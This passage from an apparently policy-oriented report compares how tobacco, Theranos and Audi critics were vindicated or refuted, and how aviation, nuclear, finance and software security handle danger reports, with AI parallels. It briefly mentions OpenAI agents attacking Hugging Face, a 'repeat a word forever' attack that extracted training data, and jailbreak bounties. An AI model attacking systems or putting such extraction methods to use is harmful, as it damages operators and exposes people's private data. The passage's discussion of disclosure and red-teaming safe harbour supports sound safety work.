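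The public lacked proof of what the companies knew. Wigand had run research at Brown & Williamson, so he could supply some. In 1995 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the company knew nicotine was addictive and used additives to strengthen its effect. He also said that the company's former chief executive had lied to Congress about nicotine.

Wigand had signed a confidentiality contract when he left in 1993, and Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1995) mentions that he received severance payments. The payments make his contract easier to defend than OpenAI's exit papers, which offered people only the equity they had already earned, but his contract still covered information about a product that killed its customers.

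In early November 1995 CBS's general counsel, Ellen Kaden, ordered *60 Minutes* to drop the story. According to the American Journalism Review, the producer, Lowell Bergman, was still checking Wigand's allegations and expected to need another month or two. Kaden feared a claim for tortious interference, in this case for inducing Wigand to break his contract. A broadcaster can defeat a defamation claim by proving its story true, but truth is much less help against an interference claim. A true story might even have raised the damages, because it would have hurt the company more.

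In Frontline's *Victor Kovner*, a media lawyer says the problem arose when Wigand's lawyer asked CBS to cover any liability under the confidentiality agreement, as well as for libel. CBS also had business reasons for caution. Westinghouse was about to buy it, and CBS's chairman, Laurence Tisch, helped to control the company that owned the cigarette maker Lorillard. Neither fact is known to have determined CBS's decision.

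Brown & Williamson sued Wigand anyway, for theft, fraud and breach of contract. A Kentucky judge ordered him not to testify in Mississippi's case against the industry, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. He testified in Mississippi despite the order. *The Wall Street Journal* published his confidential testimony early in 1996, and CBS, which by then had much less to fear, broadcast the interview that February.

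Brown & Williamson also attacked Wigand's character. CBS said in the broadcast that the company had hired investigators to search his past and a publicist to plant damaging stories about him, according to a transcript on the campaign website McSpotlight. The *Journal* examined the charges against him and found "scant evidence" for at least some of them. Wigand sued the company the day after the broadcast. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Whistle-Blower Files Suit Against Tobacco Company" reports his lawyer's complaint that the company had obtained Wigand's credit card bills and interviewed relatives from an earlier marriage.

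Brown & Williamson also subpoenaed CBS, but a court threw the subpoenas out. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the court worried that such demands would cause news organisations "enormous depletions of time and resources". The nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025 made a similar complaint, but no judge ruled on it.

Leaked documents made Wigand, a former employee with a grievance and a broken contract, much harder to dismiss. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had copied thousands of pages at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, and in 1994 a set reached the University of California, San Francisco. The company went to court to get them back but failed, and the university put them online in 1995. One of the documents was a 1963 memo in which the company's top lawyer described nicotine as addictive and cigarettes as a way of selling it.

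State attorneys general had started suing the industry in 1994, before Wigand spoke, and their lawsuits forced the release of millions more pages. In November 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 52 states and territories. Bommasani and colleagues put the payments over the first 25 years at between $200 billion and $240 billion. Brown & Williamson had dropped its suit against Wigand in 1997, during earlier settlement talks.

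The settlement came three years after the interview but more than 40 years after the industry's campaign of doubt began. The states had to act through the courts partly because no federal health regulator had clear authority over cigarettes. In a case that Brown & Williamson had brought, the Supreme Court confirmed in 2000 that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate them. Congress did not give the agency that authority until 2009.

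### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian start-up founded by Elizabeth Holmes, said it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Investors valued it at about $9 billion. Two young employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, saw the company's own testing machine, the Edison, repeatedly fail quality checks. Shultz complained to Holmes in 2014, got an insulting reply from her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, and resigned. Cheung left at about the same time.

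Both later spoke to John Carreyrou, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*. Theranos hired the law firm Boies Schiller, whose lawyers confronted Shultz at the house of his grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, who sat on the Theranos board. They pressed the younger Shultz to sign a statement about his contact with the reporter, and he refused. The *Journal* later reported that his parents had spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence. Cheung received a letter accusing her of revealing trade secrets and threatening to sue.

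A company that builds a new testing machine has trade secrets, including the machine's design. How often the machine fails its checks is different, because knowing the Edison's failure rate would not help a competitor build one but could lead a patient not to rely on its results.

In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that licenses medical laboratories. Inspectors arrived within days. They were still at work when the *Journal* published its first article in mid-October, so the article didn't prompt the inspection. CMS (2016) describes the visit as a routine recertification combined with a complaint survey, which fits the view that Cheung's letter helped prompt it.

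In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that its practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient safety" (Nusca, 2016). According to KQED, the agency uses the phrase for a situation likely to cause serious injury, harm or death. The laboratory had failed five of the main federal requirements, most seriously in hematology, the testing of blood cells and clotting. Only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories had a deficiency in that category, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*.

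At first the agency would not release the detailed findings. The *Journal* learned of them in March and reported that Theranos had given 81 patients hematology results over six months despite erratic quality checks (Fortune, 2016).

Theranos had sent CMS a written defence in February. The agency's reply in March rejected it nearly point by point:

- The company cited exhibits that weren't in the material it had sent.
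- It concluded repeatedly that it expected no effect on patients, without explaining how it knew.
- It had no written procedure for checking the quality of the Edison's results until 15 May 2014, by which time Cheung and Shultz had left.
- It proposed to cancel patients' results from periods when repeated measurements of a control sample varied by more than 30%, but did not say which periods it had reviewed.

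Several other failings concerned machines that Theranos had bought from Siemens. So the inspectors found a badly run laboratory as well as an unreliable invention, a broader problem than the one Cheung and Shultz are best known for reporting.

CMS made its finding of immediate jeopardy about four months after Cheung's letter. It then proposed to revoke the laboratory's licence and ban its owners from the business for two years, according to the trade newsletter Dark Daily (2016). G2 Intelligence's *Government Scrutiny of Theranos Increases* also reports a threatened fine of $10,000 a day. The agency imposed the ban and the revocation in July 2016. Theranos closed in 2018, and in 2022 juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud.

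Even so, the threats worked for a while. Theranos kept selling tests to patients for more than a year after Shultz complained, and a poorer or less stubborn family might have settled. Federal immunity for people who report trade secrets to officials in confidence became law only in May 2016. It would now cover much of what Cheung did.

### The Audi 5000

By early 1982, 107 customers had told Audi that their cars had suddenly accelerated and crashed, according to Multinational Monitor (1987). Audi said it could find nothing wrong with the cars, but it suspected that floor mats were catching the accelerator pedal and carried out the first of five recalls. In March 1986, New York's attorney general, a group of owners and the consumer group Center for Auto Safety demanded a federal investigation, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *How Ford Concealed Evidence of Electronically-Caused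 UA and What it Means Today*.

On 23 November 1986, *60 Minutes* told the story to a national audience. It interviewed a mother who had run over her six-year-old son and insisted that her foot had been on the brake. According to Niedermeyer (2007), in *The Audi 5000 Intended Unintended Acceleration Debacle*, the police wrote in their report that her foot had slipped off the brake and onto the accelerator.

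CBS also showed an Audi moving off with nobody touching the accelerator. Viewers did not see the canister of compressed air on the floor, which an expert had connected to a hole drilled in the transmission. Niedermeyer's more basic objection is that a car's brakes are far stronger than its engine, so a driver who pressed hard on working brakes would have stopped the car.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), commissioned two studies from engineers at the Department of Transportation. One concerned the Audi, and the other covered ten models from several makers. Pollard and Sussman (1989), in *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*, the broader study, reasoned by elimination:

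1. An engine can produce full power only if the throttle, the valve that lets in air, is open.
2. Only the driver's foot or the cruise control can open it fully. A stuck throttle or a broken part leaves traces that an investigator can find.
3. Months of tests with heat, cold, faulty power supplies and electrical interference produced no cruise-control failure that could explain the crashes.
4. Failed brakes leave physical evidence, and among thousands of reported cases only a handful had any. The engineers could find no way for brakes to fail and then repair themselves.
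5. In cases without such evidence, the driver must have pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, or both at once.

They acknowledged that a single fault in the 1983 Audi's cruise control could in theory open the throttle, but nobody had ever documented such a failure, and most of the cars involved didn't have that unit.

The car was partly to blame, however. Its pedals were close together and felt alike, which made it easier to press the wrong one, especially for drivers used to American cars. Some Audis also had a faulty idle stabiliser, which regulates the engine's speed when the car isn't moving. The fault could make the car lurch forward for up to two seconds. The lurch was far too weak to be the runaway acceleration that people described, but it could startle a driver into pressing the wrong pedal. NHTSA's test centre tried this on 32 people in an Audi whose idle speed the experimenter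 could raise without warning. One of them hit the accelerator, and the experimenter had to shut off the engine.

In line with the diagnosis, Audi fitted a lock that kept the car in park until the driver pressed the brake. Cars with the lock had a complaint rate about 60% lower than cars without it. The critics were wrong about the cause, but their pressure probably helped make the cars safer.

NHTSA closed its Audi investigation in July 1989, concluding that the main cause was drivers unknowingly pressing the accelerator. Niedermeyer writes that CBS never retracted its report and called the government's finding "an opinion". Some people still reject the finding. In October 2025 the Center for Auto Safety's website carried *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause* (Belt, 2025), whose full title ends by calling the conclusion wrong.

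### What the accusation cost Audi

Audi's American sales fell from a peak of about 74,000 cars a year to 23,000 in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audi Safety Probe Ended* (1989), and to 12,283 in 1991, according to the car blog post *1986 Audi 5000 CS Turbo*. The newspaper dates the peak to 1984 and the blog to 1985. The newspaper's earlier figure of 67,718 cars for most of 1985 fits the blog's date better. At the median new Audi price of $20,300 given by the Los Angeles Times (1986), the fall to 1988 cut sales by about a billion dollars a year.

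Owners also lost money. A month after the broadcast, some dealers around Washington were accepting mint-condition 1985 Audis as trade-ins at about half their former value. Owners sued Audi over the loss in a class action on behalf of some 300,000 people, according to Huber (1989) in *Manufacturing the Audi Scare*. He counted more than 140 lawsuits against the company in all. Huber was a fierce critic of liability lawyers and not a neutral source, but a jury did find no defect in the car of the mother on *60 Minutes*.

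CBS deserves at most part of the blame for the collapse in sales. Sales for 1986 were 17.3% below the previous year's by late December, and the broadcast could have affected only the last five weeks. The dollar also lost roughly half its value against the German mark between early 1985 and the end of 1987, which made German cars more expensive. Lexus arrived in 1989 and took many of the same customers.

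Some of the damage did come from the accusation. Sullivan (1990), in *Measuring Image Spillovers in Umbrella-Branded Products*, estimated that the 5000's troubles had reduced demand for other Audi models, which nobody had accused of anything comparable. A rising price or a new rival would not obviously explain that drop.

This is the best evidence that criticism can do lasting harm to a company that doesn't deserve it. The official finding came two years and eight months after the broadcast, and sales roughly halved again after the finding.

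The false alarm may also have harmed drivers whose cars had real faults. Allan Kam, a former NHTSA enforcement lawyer, said that investigators treated the 1989 report as "the gold standard" and became extremely sceptical of later complaints, according to ProPublica. Toyota later paid a $1.2 billion penalty for misleading the public about floor mats and sticking pedals that made its cars accelerate. Toyota was responsible for that deception, but a regulator used to blaming drivers was probably slower to suspect a fault in the car.

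### What separated the true charges from the false one

| | Brown & Williamson | Theranos | Audi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main charge | It knew nicotine was addictive and denied it | It sold unreliable blood tests | The cars accelerated by themselves while the brakes failed |
| The company's answer | Wigand had broken his contract | Former staff had revealed trade secrets | It could find nothing wrong with the cars |
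| Who settled the question | State lawsuits and internal documents | Federal laboratory inspectors | Federal engineers |
| Time from wide publicity to an answer | About three years from Wigand's interview | About three months from the first article | Two years and eight months |
| Cost to the company | A share of more than $200 billion | Its business, and prison for its leaders | Most of its US sales, though not all because of the charge |
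| Cost to the critics | A lawsuit and an investigation of Wigand's private life | Legal threats and more than $400,000 in fees | Very little |

Both the accurate accusations and the false one came from first-hand witnesses. The Audi drivers had been in the cars and were mostly sincere. Pollard and Sussman suggest that an overloaded driver may remember what they meant their foot to do rather than what it did. Wigand and Cheung were also first-hand witnesses, but they described things that left records, such as memos and quality checks, so other people could compare their accounts with those records.

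The number of complaints was also little help in judging whether the car was at fault. The National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* gives a rate of 556 complaints per 100,000 Audi 5000s, compared with 28 for the average vehicle. NHTSA calculated the figure in 1988, after two years of publicity. Pollard and Sussman found that complaints peaked when television networks discussed the problem, and they cited survey research in which people who suspected a cover-up were twice as likely to complain. A driver who would have blamed her own foot before the publicity might have blamed the car afterward, so the accusation helped produce some of the evidence that seemed to confirm it. But the rate had also been high before the broadcast, probably in part because of the pedals.

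Independent tests were much more informative, but their value depended on their design. The Audi with the hidden canister showed only that pumping air into a car's transmission could make it move. The experiment with 32 drivers tested how people react when a car lurches, which was the point in dispute.

How quickly each criticism was settled depended on whether officials could get the evidence. CMS could inspect a laboratory and check its records against written rules that thousands of other laboratories met. NHTSA had plenty of cars to examine, but it needed longer because it had to rule out every plausible fault rather than find one. No agency could demand the tobacco companies' research, so it stayed secret until lawyers and a paralegal made it public.

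### How far AI companies resemble each case

Anyone who can use an AI model can test it, as anyone could test an Audi. Critics can also stage a demonstration as misleading as the one on CBS. If someone publishes a transcript of a chatbot threatening its user but leaves out the instructions that led to the threat, readers will think the chatbot made it unprompted. Coxon's television account of the Hugging Face attack was incomplete in a similar way.

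An AI company that critics accuse unfairly may find it harder to clear its name than Audi did. Engineers could inspect a crashed car and show that the brakes worked, but inspecting today's models cannot disprove a forecast that some future model will kill people, so the company could remain under suspicion for years. So far, criticism has not driven customers away from any AI company on anything like the scale it did from Audi. Many customers probably don't connect a distant catastrophe with the AI products they buy, whereas Audi drivers feared for the children in their own driveways.

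Theranos is the closest parallel to claims that an AI company skipped checks it says it made. The proof would be in internal records, as it was at Theranos, and the people who know about those records have usually signed confidentiality agreements. But AI companies sell products that customers can see working, and nothing public suggests a fraud like Holmes's. There is also no agreed standard for judging AI companies' checks. Laboratory inspectors had rules specifying what a quality-control procedure must include, whereas OpenAI and The Midas Project disagreed even about when OpenAI's own safeguards applied to GPT-5.3-Codex.

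The tobacco comparison has had the most influence on policy. A group of academics published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for it in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. The academics conclude from tobacco's history that a company with private knowledge of a risk can distort public understanding for decades unless the law makes it disclose what it knows. They add that disclosure is not enough without independent checks, because cigarette makers spread doubt about evidence that was already public.

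Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives, and they note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. Some people who commented on their draft went further, arguing that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco or oil companies ever were.

Tobacco companies denied a danger that doctors had already measured in thousands of deaths, while the heads of AI companies talk openly about dangers that nobody can measure yet. An executive who says his product could be catastrophic is hardly following the tobacco strategy, though he may be hiding smaller and more immediate problems, such as the warning signs that OpenAI saw weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The warnings were also right in all three of the report's main case studies, on the early internet, tobacco and energy. If the academics had included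 the Audi case, they would have had to ask how a company can answer a false alarm. The independent checks they propose would have helped there too, because a faster investigation might have spared Audi some of its losses.

The commenters cited published safety frameworks as a sign of cooperation, but since June 2025 four leading companies have weakened or dropped their pause pledges, which makes that part of the argument weaker. Anthropic, however, has let METR's staff see many of its records, whereas Brown & Williamson went to court to keep its own from the public.

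## How aviation, nuclear power, finance and software security handle reports of danger

Jeffrey Wigand took what he knew about nicotine to a television programme when no federal health regulator had clear authority over cigarettes. People who work in aviation, nuclear power and finance have official channels for reporting danger. Software researchers have built similar channels of their own, mostly without help from the law. Aviation is also the best available test of the objection that public blame makes people inside a company less frank.

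### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), airlines had no system for sharing such details with one another.

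The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and within months asked NASA, the space agency, to run it. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots had good reason not to confess to it. NASA can't punish anybody. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends NASA an account of something unsafe, which may be her own mistake.
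2. Two analysts read it within five working days. An analyst may phone her to clear up details.
3. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries her name, stamped with the date, as proof that she reported. It removes anything that could identify her or others in the report, and eventually destroys the original.
4. If the hazard could endanger other flights, NASA alerts whoever has the power to fix it.
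5. NASA adds some of the reports, fewer than 20% according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, to a database that anyone can search.

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart, flies through closed airspace and reports it to NASA the next day. A month later, the FAA spots her on a radar recording. The FAA can't use her report against her, though it can still find that she broke the rule. It will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets the four conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Her violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years, and she must have reported to NASA within ten days.

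NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. In 2023 it passed on a concern about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards but agreed to enlarge a painted cross and move it closer to the runway edge, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. In 50 years NASA's reporting system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports.

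The secrecy protects airlines as well as pilots. A passenger can read in the database that a crew nearly landed on the wrong runway, but not which airline employed them. ASRS is therefore good at finding hazards but nearly useless for holding a particular company to account.

### Accidents and the separate investigator

The confidentiality does not cover accident reports, which NASA forwards to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) with the reporter's name attached.

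The NTSB investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, so it can criticise the FAA as readily as it criticises airlines. It can subpoena records and take charge of the wreckage. Airlines, manufacturers and unions supply experts to help establish the facts, but the board keeps their lawyers and insurers out of the investigation and writes the conclusions itself. It then publishes a report that names the companies, gives a probable cause and recommends changes.

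The National Transportation Safety Board can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. The FAA must answer the board's recommendations but may reject them. Federal law also bars the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to treat its investigators as opponents.

The NTSB may publish a trade secret when doing so is necessary to protect health and safety, but it must first notify the owner and, unless the delay would itself be dangerous, give them a chance to comment. In METR's inquiry at OpenAI, by contrast, the company decided which non-public information to remove from the report.

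### Does blame make people less frank?

Aviation's history gives some support to the fear that staff who expect leaks will be less candid. The FAA concluded in 1975 that the reporting programme would work much better if NASA received the reports, because guaranteed anonymity would bring in more information. Even then, pilots were sceptical at first, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The programme received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, and it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month.

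These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. There are many more flights than in 1976, people can now file online, and airlines can send in copies of reports from their internal systems. The total fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the industry, and the drop is unlikely to mean that pilots became less honest. Some pilots also file mainly to get the waiver. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, advises caution about any statistic based only on how common such reports are.

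Still, pilots would have been unlikely to send two million accounts of their own and other people's mistakes to an agency that could suspend them. Removing the fear of personal punishment probably does lead to more reports.

The objection to public criticism of AI companies is that blaming a company also discourages people from reporting danger. Aviation gives little support to that. Pilots kept reporting throughout the 50 years in which ASRS grew, even as the NTSB published reports faulting named airlines and manufacturers, newspapers covered the crashes, and bereaved families sued. The arrangement works because NASA keeps pilots' own reports of near misses separate from public inquiries into disasters.

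Part of the objection still holds. An ASRS reporter chooses to write to an outside body, whereas an engineer who argues against a product launch in an internal memo is writing for her colleagues and cannot take her name off it. If the memo leaks, she gets no waiver. Aviation's figures don't show how many such memos are never written.

AI developers could still benefit from a system like ASRS. OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and other companies running similar tests might have tightened their defences if they had heard about those signs. United's crew gave a similar warning in 1974, which also stayed within one company.

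### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and keeps inspectors at the plants. Unlike NASA, it punishes the companies reported to it, so it protects the people who report but not their employers.

Anyone can raise a concern with the NRC. The agency encourages workers to go to their own managers first, because the operator has primary responsibility for safety and is best placed to act, but they can go straight to the agency (NRC, 2017). An allegation coordinator contacts the worker to check that the agency has understood the concern, and normally sends a letter within 30 days. A board of NRC staff and managers then arranges an evaluation, according to an NRC brochure. Workers don't have to give their names. If they do, the agency shares the names only with staff who need to know, and it can tell the workers what it found.

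The protection against retaliation dates from a 1978 amendment to the Energy Reorganization Act. It covers workers even if they raise a concern only inside the company. The NRC's *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations* summarises a 1986 letter to Duke Power in which the agency set out this view, after an operator had disputed it.

In the nuclear industry, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also bars any term in an employment agreement or settlement that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" an employee from protected activity, such as giving the NRC information. The word "discourage" matters because a clause can frighten people even if no court would enforce it, as the disputes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind showed. Unlike section 43J in Britain, the nuclear rule covers terms that merely discourage people, but it doesn't create a general right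 to criticise an operator in the press.

The NRC can penalise an operator that retaliates against a worker, but it cannot give her back her job or her lost pay. To recover those, she must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days.

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Retaliation, which the agency calls discrimination, was the largest category. Only 41% of the retaliation concerns at reactors met the test for an investigation, which requires that the alleged facts, if true, would reasonably suggest that an employer had punished someone for raising a concern. By the end of April 2025 the agency had not confirmed any of the retaliation concerns raised in 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of the closed cases that had passed the test, 83% ended because the worker withdrew, which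 may have been because the employer had given them what they wanted or because they had run out of patience.

The agency does better with technical matters, but over five years it substantiated only about 22% of concerns about reactors. The rest were not necessarily false, since a sincere concern can be impossible to prove.

NRC staff can read operators' confidential designs and records, and a company can ask the agency to withhold them from the public. The NRC publishes the number of allegations from workers at each named reactor site, but leaves out smaller licensees, where a manager might guess who had complained.

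In 2024 the typical site had three allegations. Two sites had far more, even after the NRC adjusted for workforce size. Saint Lucie, in Florida, went from four to 20, and Quad Cities, in Illinois, from three to 11. At Saint Lucie, inspectors interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their own managers. Senior managers' behaviour had caused this. At Quad Cities, inspectors spoke to 179 people and concluded that workers felt free to raise concerns.

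A jump in complaints led to a serious finding at one plant and reassurance at another. Safety graders in AI could likewise treat a high count as a reason to investigate rather than as a basis for a verdict. A count of zero doesn't settle the question either, since it can mean that a plant is well run or that everyone there is afraid. Saint Lucie is also relevant to the objection about frankness, because the operators there had stopped speaking up because of their own bosses, with no outside critic involved.

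The NRC can follow up a finding with a penalty. In 2025 it took 71 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions against companies and individuals, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). These covered violations of every kind, not only those that workers had reported.

### Paying for information in finance

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays for tips under a programme that Congress set up in 2010, after the financial crisis. A person who voluntarily gives the SEC original information can claim an award if it leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The award is between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC actually collects, so a case that brings in $10 million would pay $1 million to $3 million. Awards come from a fund financed by wrongdoers' penalties, at no cost to investors.

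The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists the factors that raise or lower a whistleblower's award. Important information and help during the investigation raise it, and using the company's own reporting channel first may also raise it. Unreasonable delay and taking part in the wrongdoing lower it. A whistleblower normally gets the full 30% when the award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and no factor counts against her.

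A whistleblower can report anonymously to the SEC through a lawyer. The SEC publishes its award decisions but blacks out details that would identify her, often including the company's name. The public learns about the misconduct when the SEC brings its case, and usually never learns who reported it. Documents that she or the company hands over during an investigation generally stay confidential unless the SEC uses them in its case.

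The SEC awarded over $255 million to 47 whistleblowers in the year to September 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and just over $60 million to 48 the year after. The law firm Phillips & Cohen, which represents whistleblowers, says a single award of about $98 million, split between two people, had lifted the 2024 total. Even excluding that award, payments fell by more than half. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* reports advocates' fears that people will stop coming forward. The worry is reasonable, because people have less reason to report wrongdoing if they are unlikely to be rewarded, though advocates and their lawyers also benefit from larger awards.

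Most people who report to the SEC receive no award. In the 2025 financial year it received about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people. It turned down 275 people who claimed awards and barred five claimants from its whistleblower programme for frivolous claims. One whistleblower helped the staff understand complicated transactions and saved them a good deal of time, but received no payment because the SEC had not collected anything.

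SEC Rule 21F-17 also forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the agency's staff about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could be dismissed for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC had no evidence that KBR had ever used the statement to stop anyone from reporting. In 2024, JPMorgan's securities business paid $18 million over confidentiality agreements with its customers. The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's contracts that year also relied on this rule.

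The SEC's award rules encourage people to tell their company first, but in 2018 the Supreme Court decided that the 2010 law protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. An older law protects many employees of listed companies who complain internally. Anyone it doesn't cover risks retaliation by going to the company first.

### What happens to people who report

The SEC's scheme assumes that people will report for money. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what whistleblowers want and what happens to them. They chose 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases dated from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. They spent up to three hours on most cases, recording 58 facts about each from interviews,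 news reports and academic work.

Many of the results are ranges because some facts were missing. Employers or others retaliated against at least 17 of the 30 people, and possibly 20 (57% to 67%). Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57%, but it helped at least 17%.

At least 87% seemed to have some moral motive, although at least a third also bore a grudge and 27% had a financial motive. This suggests that arguing over whether a critic is principled or bitter is often pointless, since a person can be both. Only four people, or 13%, sought anonymity. All four got it, but two later lost it.

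Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. This agrees with other research and suggests that many people go public because reporting internally didn't work.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their lists contain famous people whose reports exposed wrongdoing. The lists leave out whistleblowers who were ignored and employees who saw the same wrongdoing but kept quiet. Anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous, so 13% is almost certainly too low for whistleblowers in general.

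The bias could push the figure for retaliation in either direction. A dramatic dismissal helps to make a case famous, which would overstate retaliation, but a company may find it easier to sack an obscure employee whom no reporter is watching, which would understate it. The sample is also small. Even without bias, 17 cases out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 75%. And 43% of the cases concerned governments, with intelligence agencies well represented, so the figures are at best a rough guide to what an AI company would do.

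The study supports Beri and Baker's advice that an AI whistleblower office should protect people from retaliation and let them report anonymously. It gives weaker support for financial rewards, because only four of the 30 people had used a process that could have paid them. For rewards, Beri and Baker rely instead on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record, which they say includes more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. They also warn that an office needs staff to read the tips. The SEC has had 30 to 50 staff handling tens of thousands a year.

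### Software security and the deadline

Nobody needs a licence to sell software, and no regulator checks most of it for flaws. Outsiders find many of the flaws, and companies used to sue some of those who reported them. In 2005 Michael Lynn resigned from his job so that he could show a conference how attackers might take over Cisco routers, which direct internet traffic. Cisco and his former employer went to court to stop him from repeating the talk, although Cisco had already released a fix.

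Three years later Boston's transit authority obtained a court order preventing three students from describing weaknesses in its fare cards. The authority had attached the students' confidential report to its public court filings, which revealed more than their planned talk would have. A judge lifted the order ten days later.

Researchers and companies have gradually settled on a better procedure, called coordinated disclosure:

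1. The researcher privately sends the company enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The company confirms it and prepares a fix, while the researcher stays quiet.
3. The company releases the fix and usually credits the researcher, who can then publish.
4. If the company hasn't fixed the flaw by an agreed or announced deadline, the researcher may publish anyway.

Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If they meet the deadline, it normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. Google said in 2019 that companies had met the deadline for about 96% of the flaws Project Zero had reported. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and companies, usually allows 45 days before publication.

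The disclosure deadline lets an outsider impose a consequence that the company can't avoid by saying nothing, which public critics usually can't do. But publishing an unfixed flaw also helps criminals. Researchers accept this because they think criminals may already know about the flaw, and that some companies would never fix it without a deadline.

Many companies also pay researchers who report security flaws. The browser company Netscape offered such rewards, now called bug bounties, as early as 1995, and large companies today pay thousands of dollars for a serious flaw. A researcher who wants the money usually has to accept the programme's rules, which may forbid her to publish without permission. The company can therefore be paying for her silence as well as the information, and a researcher who cares more about warning users may do better to refuse the bounty.

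The law has changed more slowly than the practice. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but the policy doesn't stop companies from suing them.

### Safe harbour for people who test AI models

The same procedure sometimes works for AI. In 2023 researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever eventually made it produce text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing in late November.

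Many problems with AI models are less clear-cut. A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot will help to make a weapon or write racist abuse has to ask it to, which normally breaks the company's terms of use. The company may then close her account before she can finish the work. The image generator Midjourney suspended the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that it could produce near copies of film stills.

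In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and hundreds of researchers, lawyers and others signed a letter in support. They asked companies to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow sensible rules on disclosure and privacy, and not to close those people's accounts for the testing. Since a criminal could claim to be a researcher, they suggested that companies let universities or other independent bodies vouch for testers, or give suspended users a proper appeal.

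The legal promise has been easier to get than the technical one. OpenAI's disclosure policy, for example, protects security researchers who follow its rules, but no leading developer appears to have fully adopted the technical promise. Giving outsiders control over accounts is a bigger concession, and a company that reopened a real attacker's account would look foolish.

Companies have been more willing to offer bounties. OpenAI's first programme, in 2023, covered security flaws but excluded the content of the model's answers. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many subjects at once. OpenAI offered $25,000 for one in 2025 to test its defences against biological misuse. It chose the participants and made them sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is defensible for a technique that could help somebody make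 a pathogen, but it lets OpenAI decide whether the public hears about the results.

Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office to exempt tests of AI models from the ban on breaking digital locks. The office declined in October 2024, partly because the researchers' main obstacle was closed accounts, which an exemption would not reopen.

### What AI could borrow without a regulator

The table compares the four industries with AI as it stood in late 2026.

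| | Who reports, and to whom | Protection or reward | What the public sees | Company secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
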